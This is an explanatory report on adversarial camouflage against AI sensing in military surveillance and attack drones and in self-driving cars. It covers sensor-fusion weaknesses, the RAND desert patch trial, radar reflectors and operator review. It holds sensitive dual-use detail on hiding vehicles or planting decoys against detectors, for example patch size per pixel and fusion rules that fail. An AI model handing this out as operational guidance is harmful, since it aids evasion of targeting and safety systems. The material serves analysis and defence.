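Military modules may not rely on a template alone. According to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*, the TFL-1's modes include manual tracking and a neural-network mode tuned for armoured vehicles. A pilot told Hunder that his system had been trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects. A drone that recognises vehicles might find the truck again after a pattern had pulled the tracking box away, but it might also be vulnerable to attacks on detectors.

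The makers don't publish these trackers, which should hinder an attacker, because the umbrella patterns transferred poorly between models. However, Breaking Defense (2025) reported a think tank's finding that Ukraine had retrained publicly available models for its drones, so an attacker could start from the same public versions. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable, unencrypted recognition software in a drone's wreckage. An attacker who recovers such software is in a position much closer to the Irvine group's tests with a known tracker than to its flights with commercial drones.

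It is unclear how often the military systems lose a lock even without interference. The TFL-1's developers claim two to four times as many hits, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. A lost lock is also harder to correct on an attack drone than on a consumer drone. A consumer drone's operator can select the target again, but an attack drone often relies on its tracker because jamming has cut off the pilot.

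## Fooling two sensors at once: tests of camera, lidar, radar and infrared cross-checks

Almost all the attacks described so far had to fool only a camera. Many systems add a sensor that works differently, such as a thermal camera, a radar or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. A printed pattern hardly affects laser pulses, so the lidar should still find a truck that the camera misses. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expected sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, to defeat attacks on a single sensor. The experiments show that whether fusion stops an attack depends on how the system combines its sensors and on whether one object can fool both of them.

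### Where the data meet

*Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) groups fusion designs by the stage at which they combine the sensors' data. In data-level fusion, the software uses one sensor's results to add to or select from the other sensor's input. For example, after a detector finds a truck in the camera image, the software examines only the lidar points in that direction.

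In feature-level fusion, a neural network turns each sensor's data into numbers called features, then combines the features from both sensors to produce a single set of detections. Most leading research models work this way. In decision-level fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a later stage merges the two lists of detected objects, often by fixed rules. The open-source driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI use decision-level fusion.

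### Two sensors that each miss one truck in ten

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10 percent of trucks. The chance that both miss the same truck is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera missed)

Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 10 percent of trucks. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 1 percent. But a tree or thick fog can block both sensors. If the lidar misses half of the trucks that the camera misses, the pair misses 5 percent. If both sensors always miss the same trucks, the pair misses 10 percent and the lidar adds nothing.

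These figures assume that a detection from either sensor is enough. If both sensors must agree, the system misses a truck whenever either sensor does, which happens 19 percent of the time if their errors are independent. The table adds an attack that fools a sensor 90 percent of the time. It also assumes independent errors, and that a sensor not under attack is wrong 10 percent of the time, whether by missing a real truck or by reporting a false one.

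| Outcome | Either sensor suffices | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Real truck missed, no attack | 1% | 19% |
| Real truck missed, hiding attack on the camera | 9% | 91% |
| Real truck missed, hiding attack on both sensors | 81% | 99% |
| False truck reported, appearing attack on the camera | 91% | 9% |
| False truck reported, appearing attack on both sensors | 99% | 81% |

If a system reports an object when either sensor detects it, hiding the object from the camera alone won't work, but a fake object shown to one sensor will be accepted. Requiring both sensors to agree keeps out the fake object but lets the hiding attack succeed. With two sensors, a fixed rule can't protect against both attacks. Some designs also require agreement without an explicit rule. If the software examines lidar points only where the camera has found something, an attacker who hides a truck from the camera hides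 it from the whole system, even if it shows up clearly in the lidar data.

If three sensors each independently miss 10 percent of trucks, a majority vote among them misses 2.8 percent. If a patch always fools the camera, both of the other sensors have to detect the truck, and the miss rate rises to 19 percent. The RAND scenario uses a camera, radar and intercepted signals. A majority vote there would miss a truck with a working patch and its radio switched off, even if the radar imaged it perfectly, because the other two sensors would not detect it.

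### One shape against camera and lidar

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried to fool both sensors with one object. Paint has little effect on a lidar because it changes an object's colour but not its shape. Changing the shape moves the points that a lidar measures and also alters the shading and outline in a camera image. The group therefore changed only the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car.

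They started with a 3D model of the ordinary object and looked for the altered shape S′ that minimises

average over t of [ camera score(t(S′)) + lidar score(t(S′)) ] + λ × penalty(S′)

Here t is a random rotation and shift of the object on the road, as in the expectation over transformation method. The scores are the two detectors' confidence that an object is there. The penalty discourages rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look odd. No point on the surface could move more than 2 centimetres along any axis.

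The lidar software made this difficult because it sorts the points into a grid of cells and passes on summaries, such as the number of points in each cell. A tiny change to the cone usually leaves every count the same, but a count jumps when a point crosses into another cell. An optimiser that follows slopes can't use counts that stay flat and then jump, so Cao and colleagues replaced the jump with a steep but smooth curve during optimisation. A genetic algorithm, which doesn't need slopes, succeeded in only 9 percent of scenes, and random dents of similar size succeeded in 8 percent.

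They tested the shapes against four pairings of camera and lidar networks, three from Apollo and one from Autoware.AI, by digitally inserting each object into 100 recorded road scenes. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the object, because then no rule for merging their results could recover it. The attack succeeded in every scene with the cone and the bench, and in 91 to 97 percent of scenes with the toy car. When they limited the movement to 1 centimetre, the attack with the cone still succeeded in 93 percent.

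There is less physical evidence. The group printed a full-size altered cube, 75 centimetres on each side, and drove a lidar-equipped vehicle around it. The lidar network detected the altered cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. The group lost access to the vehicle before they could test the camera too, so they tested both sensors indoors with a cone and road at about one-seventh scale. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected the ordinary cone at 19.

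The 20 positions correspond to a real distance of 3 to 3.5 metres. The group gives 7 metres as the braking distance at 25 mph, so the miniature test covers only distances too short for a car at that speed to stop. The shape succeeded more than 95 percent of the time at 5 to 35 metres, but that evidence comes from digitally inserted cones.

In a driving simulator, the group placed the cone in front of a car that Apollo was driving at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100. Every run used the same cone on the same road, so the result shows that the attack is repeatable but not that it would work elsewhere. In the logs, both networks missed the altered cone in every frame. The errors were therefore almost perfectly correlated between the sensors and over time, and neither the second sensor nor the tracker had a correct detection to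 use.

The attack assumes full knowledge of both networks, although toy cars designed to fool one pair of networks also fooled the other pairs about 75 percent of the time. Of the defences the group tried on the cone, smoothing the sensor data worked best, lowering the attack's success rate to 66 percent without affecting detection of ordinary cones. The group suggests that adding radar might help but didn't test it, and notes that shape affects radar returns too.

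The same dents would not hide a truck from a surveillance drone. In the earlier example, each pixel covered 20 centimetres of the truck, so a 2-centimetre dent would be a tenth of a pixel. To have a similar effect from that distance, an attacker would need frames, panels or nets that change the truck's outline by tens of centimetres, which would start to resemble ordinary camouflage.

### A camera patch that spoils good lidar data

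Cao and colleagues had to defeat two detectors because Apollo keeps them separate. In a model that merges features, fooling one sensor may be enough. Cheng and colleagues attacked six camera-lidar models with patches that changed only the camera data.

The attack targeted the camera, which seemed to matter less than the lidar. One of the models, BEVFusion-PKU, has an average precision of 0.679 on a standard driving dataset with both sensors. A version trained on lidar alone scores 0.649, and one trained on the camera alone scores 0.227. Because the camera adds very little in normal use, one might expect a corrupted camera image to do little harm.

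The reason it can do a lot of harm is visible in a simple model of the merging step. If a is a camera feature and b a lidar feature, a fused feature is a weighted sum:

c = w₁a + w₂b

If a patch changes a by Δ, then c changes by w₁Δ. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the lidar, and both features normally equal 1, so c is 1. If the patch pushes the camera feature to −9, c becomes −1, even though the lidar feature is correct and has four times the weight. A small weight gives little protection when the attacker can make Δ large. In a real network, each camera feature can affect many fused features, so the error spreads. Later layers then have no clean copy of the lidar data to check against unless the designers provide one.

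Cheng and colleagues tested two kinds of patch. They placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road in front of a stationary car to hide whatever was nearby. They fixed a 1 metre square patch to the back of a vehicle ahead to hide that vehicle. The models discard detections that score below 0.3.

| Model | Loss of average precision, patch on road | Score of patched vehicle, before | Score of patched vehicle, after |
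|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 57% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 38% | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| PointAugmenting | 1% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| UVTR | none | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| DeepInteraction | none | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| TransFusion | none | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The patch on the vehicle brought the average score below the threshold in all six models, while the patch on the road worked against only two. Those two process the camera image with a transformer, a network that relates distant parts of a picture to each other, so a pattern on the road can affect the model's detection of a pedestrian several metres away. When the researchers retrained one of them with an older type of network that processes small neighbourhoods of the image, the areas where changes affected detection shrank to the objects themselves. The choice of image network can therefore determine whether a pattern on the ground might hide vehicles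 parked around it.

The tests favoured the attacker. Cheng and colleagues had full knowledge of each model, and they computed each patch on the first half of a recorded drive and tested it on the second half. A patch's effect also depended on its size and distance. In a simulator, the 1-metre patch still cut a vehicle's score from 0.66 to 0.15 at 15 metres, but a half-metre patch had almost no effect at that distance.

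For the physical test, the researchers printed the road patch, photographed three people standing near it, and replaced the camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photos. The people's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The lidar data came from the original recording, in which other people stood in the same places, so no lidar scanned the scene with the patch. This shortcut is reasonable because a flat sheet barely changes the shape of a road, but it does not test a working two-sensor system.

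Cheng and colleagues did not test decision-level fusion, but they expect a camera patch to affect only the camera's own list of objects in such a system, with the outcome depending on how much weight the merging rule gives each list. Together with Cao and colleagues' results, this suggests that hiding an object is harder when the system keeps the detectors separate and accepts any object that either one reports, because the attacker then has to defeat each detector. This design also produces more false alarms and is usually somewhat less accurate when nobody is attacking.

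### Patches for visible and thermal cameras

The RAND scenario does not include lidar. Pairing an ordinary camera with a thermal one is closer to military practice. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) notes that earlier physical attacks targeted one type of camera and don't work well across both.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, again used shape, this time the outline of a flat patch. They cut the patch from white aerogel, a very light insulating material. On a pedestrian, it appears white in an ordinary camera image and, because it blocks body heat, cool in a thermal image. The patch has no printed pattern, so the attack depends only on the patch's outline and position in both images.

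A computer starts with a set of round patches, alters and combines their outlines, and keeps the ones that work best. It needs only the detectors' scores, not their internal workings. For each detector, progress is

(score without patch − score with patch) / (score without patch − detection threshold)

and the computer grades each outline by the lower of the two values. Say the threshold is 0.5. If the patch lowers the visible score from 0.9 to 0.6, it has gone three-quarters of the way. If it lowers the thermal score only from 0.8 to 0.7, it has gone a third of the way, and a third is the value that counts. Without this rule, the search could settle on a shape that defeats one camera completely and leaves the other working.

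In tests on images, the patches succeeded 73 percent of the time against YOLOv3 and 69 percent against Faster R-CNN. Wei and colleagues also put aerogel patches on people and filmed them with both types of camera. They report that the attack worked across various angles, distances, postures and settings. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) describes a more direct attack, which uses a printed poster to fool the ordinary camera and a cold patch stuck to the poster's back to fool the thermal one. It also reports successful physical tests on both cameras.

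Wei and colleagues' attack targets two separate detectors, one for each camera, so it corresponds to a system that accepts a detection from either. The targets were people, who suit an attack that uses insulation because the body is always warm. A truck parked overnight may be close to air temperature, and insulation would then change its thermal image much less. The effect should be stronger after a drive, when the engine cover is hot. The sun also warms metal and insulation at different rates, so a shape computed for one hour might fail a few hours later. Painted patterns don't have this problem. None of these three papers tested a vehicle from the air.

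### When the sensors contradict each other

Combining camera and lidar data stops some attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examines a device that fires laser pulses back at a lidar to create false points. Earlier researchers had used up to 200 such points to make lidar-only systems report a car on an empty road. The same attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against some models that also used a camera, because the camera showed nothing there.

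Hallyburton and colleagues then placed the false points directly in front of or behind a real car, as seen from the camera. A single camera image gives an object's direction but not its distance, so the car's box in the image fits the false and real points equally well. The system may then report the car as closer or farther away than it is. The attack worked against all eight models tested, five of which combined camera and lidar. The attacker needed only the car's approximate position and no knowledge of the models. Defences that check for inconsistencies, including LIFE, which compares camera and lidar data, did not expose the attack because the camera and lidar detections matched.

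The attack works only if the camera cannot measure distance. When a drone's camera points down at mapped ground, the direction to a vehicle largely determines its distance, so an attacker would have less room to place false points. The attacker would also have to keep a laser aimed at a moving aircraft.

A second limitation of checking for disagreement is that an attack on both sensors can leave the disagreement rate unchanged. In the earlier example, two sensors each miss 10 percent of trucks independently, so they disagree on 18 percent of trucks even when nobody is attacking, or 180 disagreements to look into in an area with 1,000 trucks. A patch that hides a truck from the camera 90 percent of the time raises the disagreement rate for that truck to 82 percent, which stands out over repeated looks. But if an attack makes each sensor miss the truck 90 percent of the time, still independently,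 both miss it in 81 percent of looks and they disagree in 18 percent, the same rate as for an ordinary truck.

Even when a cross-check is right to raise an alarm, it doesn't identify the faulty sensor. Cheng and colleagues make this point about cars, which have to act at once. A surveillance system can pass the conflict to an analyst or send another aircraft, but an attack drone in the last seconds before impact has to pick one sensor to rely on.

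A radar adds little protection if the software relies mainly on the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) corrupted one sensor at a time in recorded driving data and ran five camera-radar models on the result. Strong motion blur in the front camera lowered the average precision of both object detectors by 25 percent. Deleting 70 percent of the radar points lowered it by about 3 percent, and no radar attack lowered it by more than 8 percent. In one model that estimates distances, the blur multiplied the average error by five, while deleting the radar points barely changed it.

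The 25 percent figure probably understates the effect on what the front camera sees, because the dataset's cars have six cameras and Zhou and colleagues altered only the front one. Most of the strongest camera attacks lowered each detector's score to nearly the same level, as would happen if the detector missed almost everything in front of the car but still detected what the other cameras saw.

Zhou and colleagues explain that such detectors commonly first use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar points, which is why the radar attacks had so little effect. The same step also makes the detectors vulnerable to camera attacks, because the software discards even a strong radar return from a truck if the camera has missed the truck. The study used blur and lens distortion rather than patches. It also deleted radar points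 across the whole scene rather than all the points on one vehicle, so it provides little evidence about targeted attacks on the radar.

Another cross-check compares data from several vehicles or aircraft. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes software that estimates how trustworthy each platform and each tracked object is, then filters out data it rates as untrustworthy. In one test, an attack made one platform miss two of the objects it was tracking. The software quickly marked that platform as untrustworthy and kept both objects in the shared picture. The paper reports similar success in urban scenarios against attacks that added false objects or shifted objects' positions.

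That defence suits an attack on one platform, such as a hacked drone. Every drone overhead can see a patch on a truck's roof, and if they all run the same detector, they may all miss the truck. If one drone does find it, because of a better angle or a different detector, software that favours agreement between drones could discount the only correct report. Using different detectors would help more than adding drones with the same one.

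### Pairings without a test

None of these experiments paired an optical camera with synthetic aperture radar, or either one with intercepted signals, although the RAND scenario includes all three. None tested a visible-thermal patch on a vehicle filmed from a drone, or one altered object against several aircraft at once. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them.

Results from cars are a poor guide to pairings such as a drone's camera and a satellite's radar. A car's sensors view the same object at the same moment from almost the same place, while a drone and a satellite may observe a site hours apart and from different angles. This makes their errors more independent, which helps the defender because a patch or shape would have to work under two quite different sets of conditions. But it also makes any disagreement between the sensors weaker evidence of an attack, because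 a truck may have left between the two observations.

To measure how much a second sensor adds, a tester would have to record both sensors on the same altered vehicle and count how often the second misses it when the first does. Separate miss rates for the camera and the radar aren't enough to calculate this. If each sensor misses 10 percent of vehicles, the share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent.

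## RAND's desert trial: hiding a vehicle from overhead surveillance

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on the three sensors in their surveillance scenario, one at a time. The Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored the work, and RAND published it in December 2022. It is the most complete public study of these attacks in a military setting, and it concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

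In the scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with a camera, an imaging radar and intercepted signals. The enemy can't edit the sensor feeds, so it has to change something physical, such as the paint on a vehicle or the sound of a radio message.

### What the attacker has to know

Zhang and colleagues ran a small digital test to measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the model. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and it labelled 73 percent of ordinary images correctly. They then attacked it with different amounts of knowledge about the model.

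| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy therefore saved the defender only 10 percentage points. One proposed defence was to split the training data three ways and keep spare models in reserve. This backfired, as the resulting models were weaker and scored 10 to 12 percent under the same attack, compared with 18 percent for the original.

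These figures probably overstate what an outsider could do to a military system, because the attacker could alter every pixel and trained the substitute model on pictures very similar to the defender's. In the tests on production cars, the researchers had to use printed patterns designed for other models, and only 2 of 30 combinations of car and attack worked.

### The Jeep and the drone

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details of the camera trial. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a hired photographer followed it with a drone. They recorded 22 video sequences, with and without printed patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. Most of the footage was shot from 400 ft, and the rest as the drone climbed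 or descended between the ground and that height. Glare, dust and trees sometimes obscured the Jeep.

The team used three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector, one trained further on satellite images, one on photographs from aircraft, and one on RAND's own drone pictures of a Humvee. None had a "Jeep" category, and the satellite version often labeled the Jeep a building. But without patches, all three put a box around the Jeep in most frames.

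The team computed the patches for many views at once, with random rotations, sizes, positions and brightness levels. The attacker had a full copy of each model and its training images. When the team pasted the patches digitally into those images, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three models.

The printed patches did much less. At about 100 ft they stopped the models from drawing a correct box around the Jeep. Above that height the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly, and the effect disappeared.

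Even at 100 ft, the detectors in the published examples still found the Jeep, but split it into two objects. An analyst who received both boxes would still look at the Jeep. A simple tracker might also keep following it, because a box around exactly half the Jeep has an IoU of 0.5 with a box around the whole Jeep, above the minimum of 0.3 in the earlier tracking example.

The report gives no per-frame success rate for the printed patches. Hartnett and colleagues say that some of their evaluations were qualitative and that they did not explore the possible conditions systematically. They nevertheless call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which overstates the result, given the disruption at 100 ft. They tested one vehicle at one site with one method of computing patches. They also chose models that didn't fit the site well, because they expected many real users to do the same, so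 the trial provides little evidence about a detector tuned for its location or a patch computed for it.

### How large a patch would have to be

Zhang and colleagues argue that an enemy would plausibly need patches at least the size of football fields, because real surveillance aircraft watch from much further away than in the trial. They compare the 400 ft in their trial with an aircraft at 25,000 ft watching a target 250 km away. They show no calculation for the patch size, but with the same lens, a patch's width has to grow in proportion to its distance from the camera. If a patch one metre wide stops working at 100 ft, one that works from 9,000 ft has to be about 90 metres wide, roughly the length of a football field.

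This argument is weak because it assumes that the lens stays the same at every altitude. If the drone's camera had the 84-degree field of view typical of a small drone, each pixel of its video would cover about 2.6 metres of ground from 9,000 ft. The Jeep would be less than two pixels long, too small for any detector to recognise with or without a patch. A surveillance aircraft at that height carries a longer lens, which enlarges the patch and the Jeep equally. The number of pixels the patch covers is therefore a better guide than altitude to whether the patch will work.

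*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured in simulation how the effect weakens with height. The researchers computed a two-metre roof decal using only colours that their printer could reproduce, and added it to images of vehicles in a computer-generated city. The table gives the results for a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. The attacker had a full copy of this model, and the camera looked almost straight down. The pixel counts follow from the simulated camera's focal length.

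| Height | Pixels across the decal | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 75–47 | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 47–36 | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 36–28 | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 28–23 | 4% |

The pattern fails because the camera averages away its detail. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

ρ = R × g / s

where R is the number of coloured cells across the pattern, s is its width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one image pixel covers. With 256 cells across two metres and 5.6 centimetres per pixel, ρ is about 7, so each image pixel blends a block of roughly seven cells by seven. The model sees only the coarse structure that remains.

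The table suggests that a pattern needs to be about 47 pixels wide. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the resolution of the aircraft photographs that RAND used for training, that is 7 metres. At the 30 centimetres per pixel of the satellite images, it is 14 metres, which is too big for any truck. The threshold will differ between models and patterns, but a vehicle probably can't carry a large enough patch to work in satellite images and wide views.

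A detector is easier to fool when the camera zooms in, because the attacker's pattern then covers more pixels. At 2 centimetres per pixel, an 8-metre truck is 400 pixels long and a two-metre decal is 100 pixels across, which may be enough to fool the detector. Zhang and colleagues recommend running detectors on several enlarged and reduced copies of each image, or investing in one model that can recognise targets at the smallest possible size. Reducing the zoomed image to a quarter of its width leaves the truck 100 pixels long but the decal only 25. An attacker could respond with a coarser pattern, but would then have less detail to work with.

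The attack is also harder from oblique angles. Averaged over all heights, the simulated decal worked in 29 percent of cases within 10 degrees of vertical, 4 percent at 40 to 50 degrees, and none beyond 60 degrees. Shrestha and colleagues had computed the decal only for views from almost directly above. From an aircraft at 25,000 ft, the roof of a truck 250 km away is nearly edge-on and a pattern on it appears at about 3 percent of its length, so the side of the truck would be a better place for the decal.

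A single decal also has to work on every vehicle and from every height. Shrestha and colleagues fooled the model on all 24 test images when they computed a separate pattern for each image, but one printable pattern for all vehicles and views fooled it on 42 percent of them.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues add that even a patch with a 99 percent success rate would not keep a moving vehicle hidden. At 30 frames per second, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, and they say a clever algorithm could build an accurate track from these detections. The 99 percent rate is hypothetical, and no patch in the trial came close to it. The estimate also assumes uncorrelated errors, as they state in an endnote.

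The simple trackers described earlier could not use such detections. If each frame has a 1 percent chance of a detection, a tracker with H = 6 would need about a trillion frames on average, or more than a thousand years, to start a track.

A track that already exists would do better, but not by much. With R = 60, it survives a given stretch of 60 frames only if the detector finds the vehicle at least once, and the chance of that is

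1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 percent

On average the tracker would delete the track after 2.8 seconds. Even a detection that arrives in time may not match the track. If the estimated speed is wrong by 1 metre per second, the predicted position is 3.3 metres off after 3.3 seconds. For a Jeep four metres long, the IoU is then about 0.1, and the tracker rejects the match.

To follow the vehicle, a tracker would have to tolerate long gaps between detections. It could start a tentative track from a single detection and confirm it when, say, three detections within 20 seconds fit a path a vehicle could have driven. With a detection rate of 1 percent per frame, it would get at least three detections in 94 percent of 20-second periods. It would accept a detection anywhere the vehicle could have reached since the last one, rather than requiring the boxes to overlap. For a vehicle with a top speed of 15 metres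 per second, that means within 50 metres after 3.3 seconds.

When several detections fit, the tracker would keep the rival explanations and drop each one when later detections ruled it out. Engineers call this a multi-hypothesis tracker, and Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar for combining the sensors. The tracker should work well on an empty desert road, but in a town, dozens of cars might pass within those 50 metres, and it would often follow the wrong one.

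The surveillance scenario may not need a tracker. If a single detection is enough to alert an analyst, the analyst can look at the video and see the Jeep. But a detector that reports a non-existent vehicle in one frame out of 1,000 would then send 108 false alerts an hour from one video feed.

The assumption of uncorrelated errors matters just as much. If the patch fails only when the vehicle turns a corner, for 36 frames in a row every two minutes, its success rate is still 99 percent. A simple tracker gets the six detections it needs and starts a track, but deletes it two seconds after the patch starts working again, and then has no track for almost two minutes. If the patch instead works throughout 99 flights and fails throughout the hundredth, the success rate is again 99 percent, but 99 of the flights produce no detections.

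### Radar reflectors and disguised voices

For the imaging radar, Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles so that they send a radar pulse back toward its source. A reflector one foot wide makes a bright spot large enough to obscure nearby objects. The team placed public radar images of ten types of military vehicle into larger scenes and trained a detector to find and identify the vehicles. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which depends on both how accurately it draws a box around each vehicle and whether it identifies the right type.

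| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining on such images | 56% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide a vehicle, because retraining removes the effect and bright spots attract attention. Their trial supports a narrower conclusion, because they tested the retrained model with reflectors in the same central position as before and did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely. Retraining also requires someone to notice the attack, and until then the detector keeps working at the lower score. They warn that attacks causing missed detections are hard to notice because they are designed to leave no sign.

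An enemy could also transmit false radar signals, which might deceive a human analyst as well as the software. Zhang and colleagues therefore see no reason for an enemy to limit itself to noise that fools only AI. They left false signals to a separate study.

For intercepted signals, the team tried to disguise Mandarin speakers from voice-recognition software. The software correctly identified the speaker in 82 percent of unaltered clips. A computed attack that adds barely audible noise lowered this to 70 percent, while ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent and a reduced sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison puts the computed attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker recognition. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer attack that needs no copy of the model and succeeds 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air in laboratory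 tests. They say computed attacks on audio could be approaching practical use, so the audio findings are less reassuring than those for the camera.

### Patches that worked from higher up

An Australian trial had more success with printed patches. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues filmed cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Both heights are above RAND's limit of about 100 ft (30 metres). Some cars carried a printed sheet 1.2 metres long on the roof, and others stood between three patterned strips on the ground, each 3.2 metres long.

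The detector, a version of YOLOv3, gives each box a score for how likely it is to contain an object. Du and colleagues divided the average score with the patch by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack.

| Place and pattern | Score with patch ÷ score without |
|---|---|
| Street, sheet on roof | 0.20–0.34 |
| Street, strips around car | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, sheet on roof | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

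A car that normally scores 0.9 would score 0.18 at the lowest ratio, well below the detection threshold of 0.5. At a ratio of 0.75, it would score about 0.68, and the detector would still report it. The same kind of roof sheet could therefore hide one car but not another in the same car park. Moving cars scored slightly higher than most stationary ones, but the attack still worked on them.

The attacker's preparation probably explains much of the difference from RAND's result. Both teams had full copies of their target models, but Du and colleagues computed each pattern from hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they later tested it, while RAND computed its patches from other people's images of other places. An army hiding a launcher at its own base could photograph the site from its own drones, as Du and colleagues did, but one hiding a truck on a long drive would be closer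 to RAND's position.

Part of the effect may come from covering the roof with anything at all. In the Australian team's digital tests, random patterns lowered the scores by 22 to 51 percent, compared with 71 to 88 percent for the patterns computed without simulated weather. The outdoor trial included no random patterns, so its results don't show how much of the drop came from the computed design and how much from simply covering the roof. Average scores also don't record the order of the misses, so they don't show whether a tracker would have lost the cars.

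Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report similar digital results. A computed roof patch cut average precision from 56 to 6 percent, and a random patch cut it to 20 percent. Woo and Lee credit the physical results in their table to earlier work, and the figures exactly match those from Du and colleagues. Shrestha and colleagues cite the paper as independent evidence that physical attacks are weaker than digital ones, but it adds no new outdoor trial.

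Shrestha and colleagues also printed their own decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match a drone's height. In 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights, a detector found the vehicle every time, with or without the decal. That result is compatible with a true success rate for the attack of up to 13 percent. The rate in simulation was 12 percent, so the test is too small to establish whether printing weakened the attack. In the closest shots, outside the simulated range, the decal worked in one of two usable pairs.

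RAND's simulations suggest that detectors are also harder to fool than segmentation models. Against four detectors, the computed decal succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size. Against one of them, the computed decal succeeded 5.3 percent of the time and the ordinary one 4.9 percent. Most of the computed decal's apparent success therefore can't be attributed to its pattern.

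Most other defence-related work has been tested only digitally or says little about full surveillance systems. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, a Dutch study from 2020, hid whole aircraft with relatively small patches in digital tests, but left real recordings to future work. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, designed patches with colours that people would barely notice. *CBA* (2023) puts the pattern on the background around the target and describes physical attacks on aerial detection as scarce. *VFACamou* (2026) presents computer-generated camouflage clothing for soldiers, designed to keep working as a drone changes its distance and angle, and reports lower detection rates on several detectors.

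### Fusion, network access and decoys

Zhang and colleagues never ran the three sensors together. They instead argued that fusion would defeat an attack on one sensor, and supported this with a study of the 2018 Uber crash. The crash also made them doubt simple majority voting, because two of the car's three sensor systems failed to correctly identify the woman it hit. An unusual object can confuse several systems at once, even without an attacker.

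The trial also left out attacks through the defender's own network. An intruder who can edit the video isn't bound by the limits on size and height, and the digital patches in the trial show how effective such an attack could be. The trial is therefore no evidence that a system with a compromised data link is safe.

The largest omission is the appearing attack, in which a decoy pattern makes the detector report a target that isn't there. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding, because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. A decoy pattern doesn't have to fit on a vehicle or move with one, so an enemy could paint it across a large area of ground. By the same arithmetic as the 3.3-second estimate, if one detection is enough to alert an analyst, a decoy that fools the detector in only 1 percent of frames would produce a new alert every 3.3 seconds. Someone would have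 to check about 1,080 alerts an hour.

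## Operator review: the 2003 Patriot shootdowns and experiments on human checking

In RAND's surveillance scenario, analysts check only what the software flags, so they can reject a decoy painted on the ground but never see a truck the detector missed.

Operator review is a two-sensor rule in which both sensors must agree, with a person as the second sensor. How well it stops attacks that make the system detect an object that isn't there depends partly on whether the person's errors are independent of the machine's. The errors may not be independent if the person reads the machine's label before looking at anything else.

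### A day of drone video

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 drones each record 10 hours of video a day at 30 frames per second. That makes 21.6 million frames, or 200 hours of viewing. The detector finds 90 of the 100 target trucks that drive past and also raises 1,110 false alarms. If the software groups all the frames of one object into a single alert, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each alert, the review takes 10 hours instead of 200.

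| | Ordinary day | Patches hide 50 of the trucks | Decoys add 2,400 false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target trucks the detector misses | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| Alerts to review | 1,200 | 1,155 | 3,600 |
| Reviewer hours needed | 10 | 9.6 | 30 |

On an ordinary day, reviewers who accept every real truck and reject 90 percent of the 1,110 false alarms leave 111. This raises the share of real trucks among the reported targets from 7.5 to 45 percent.

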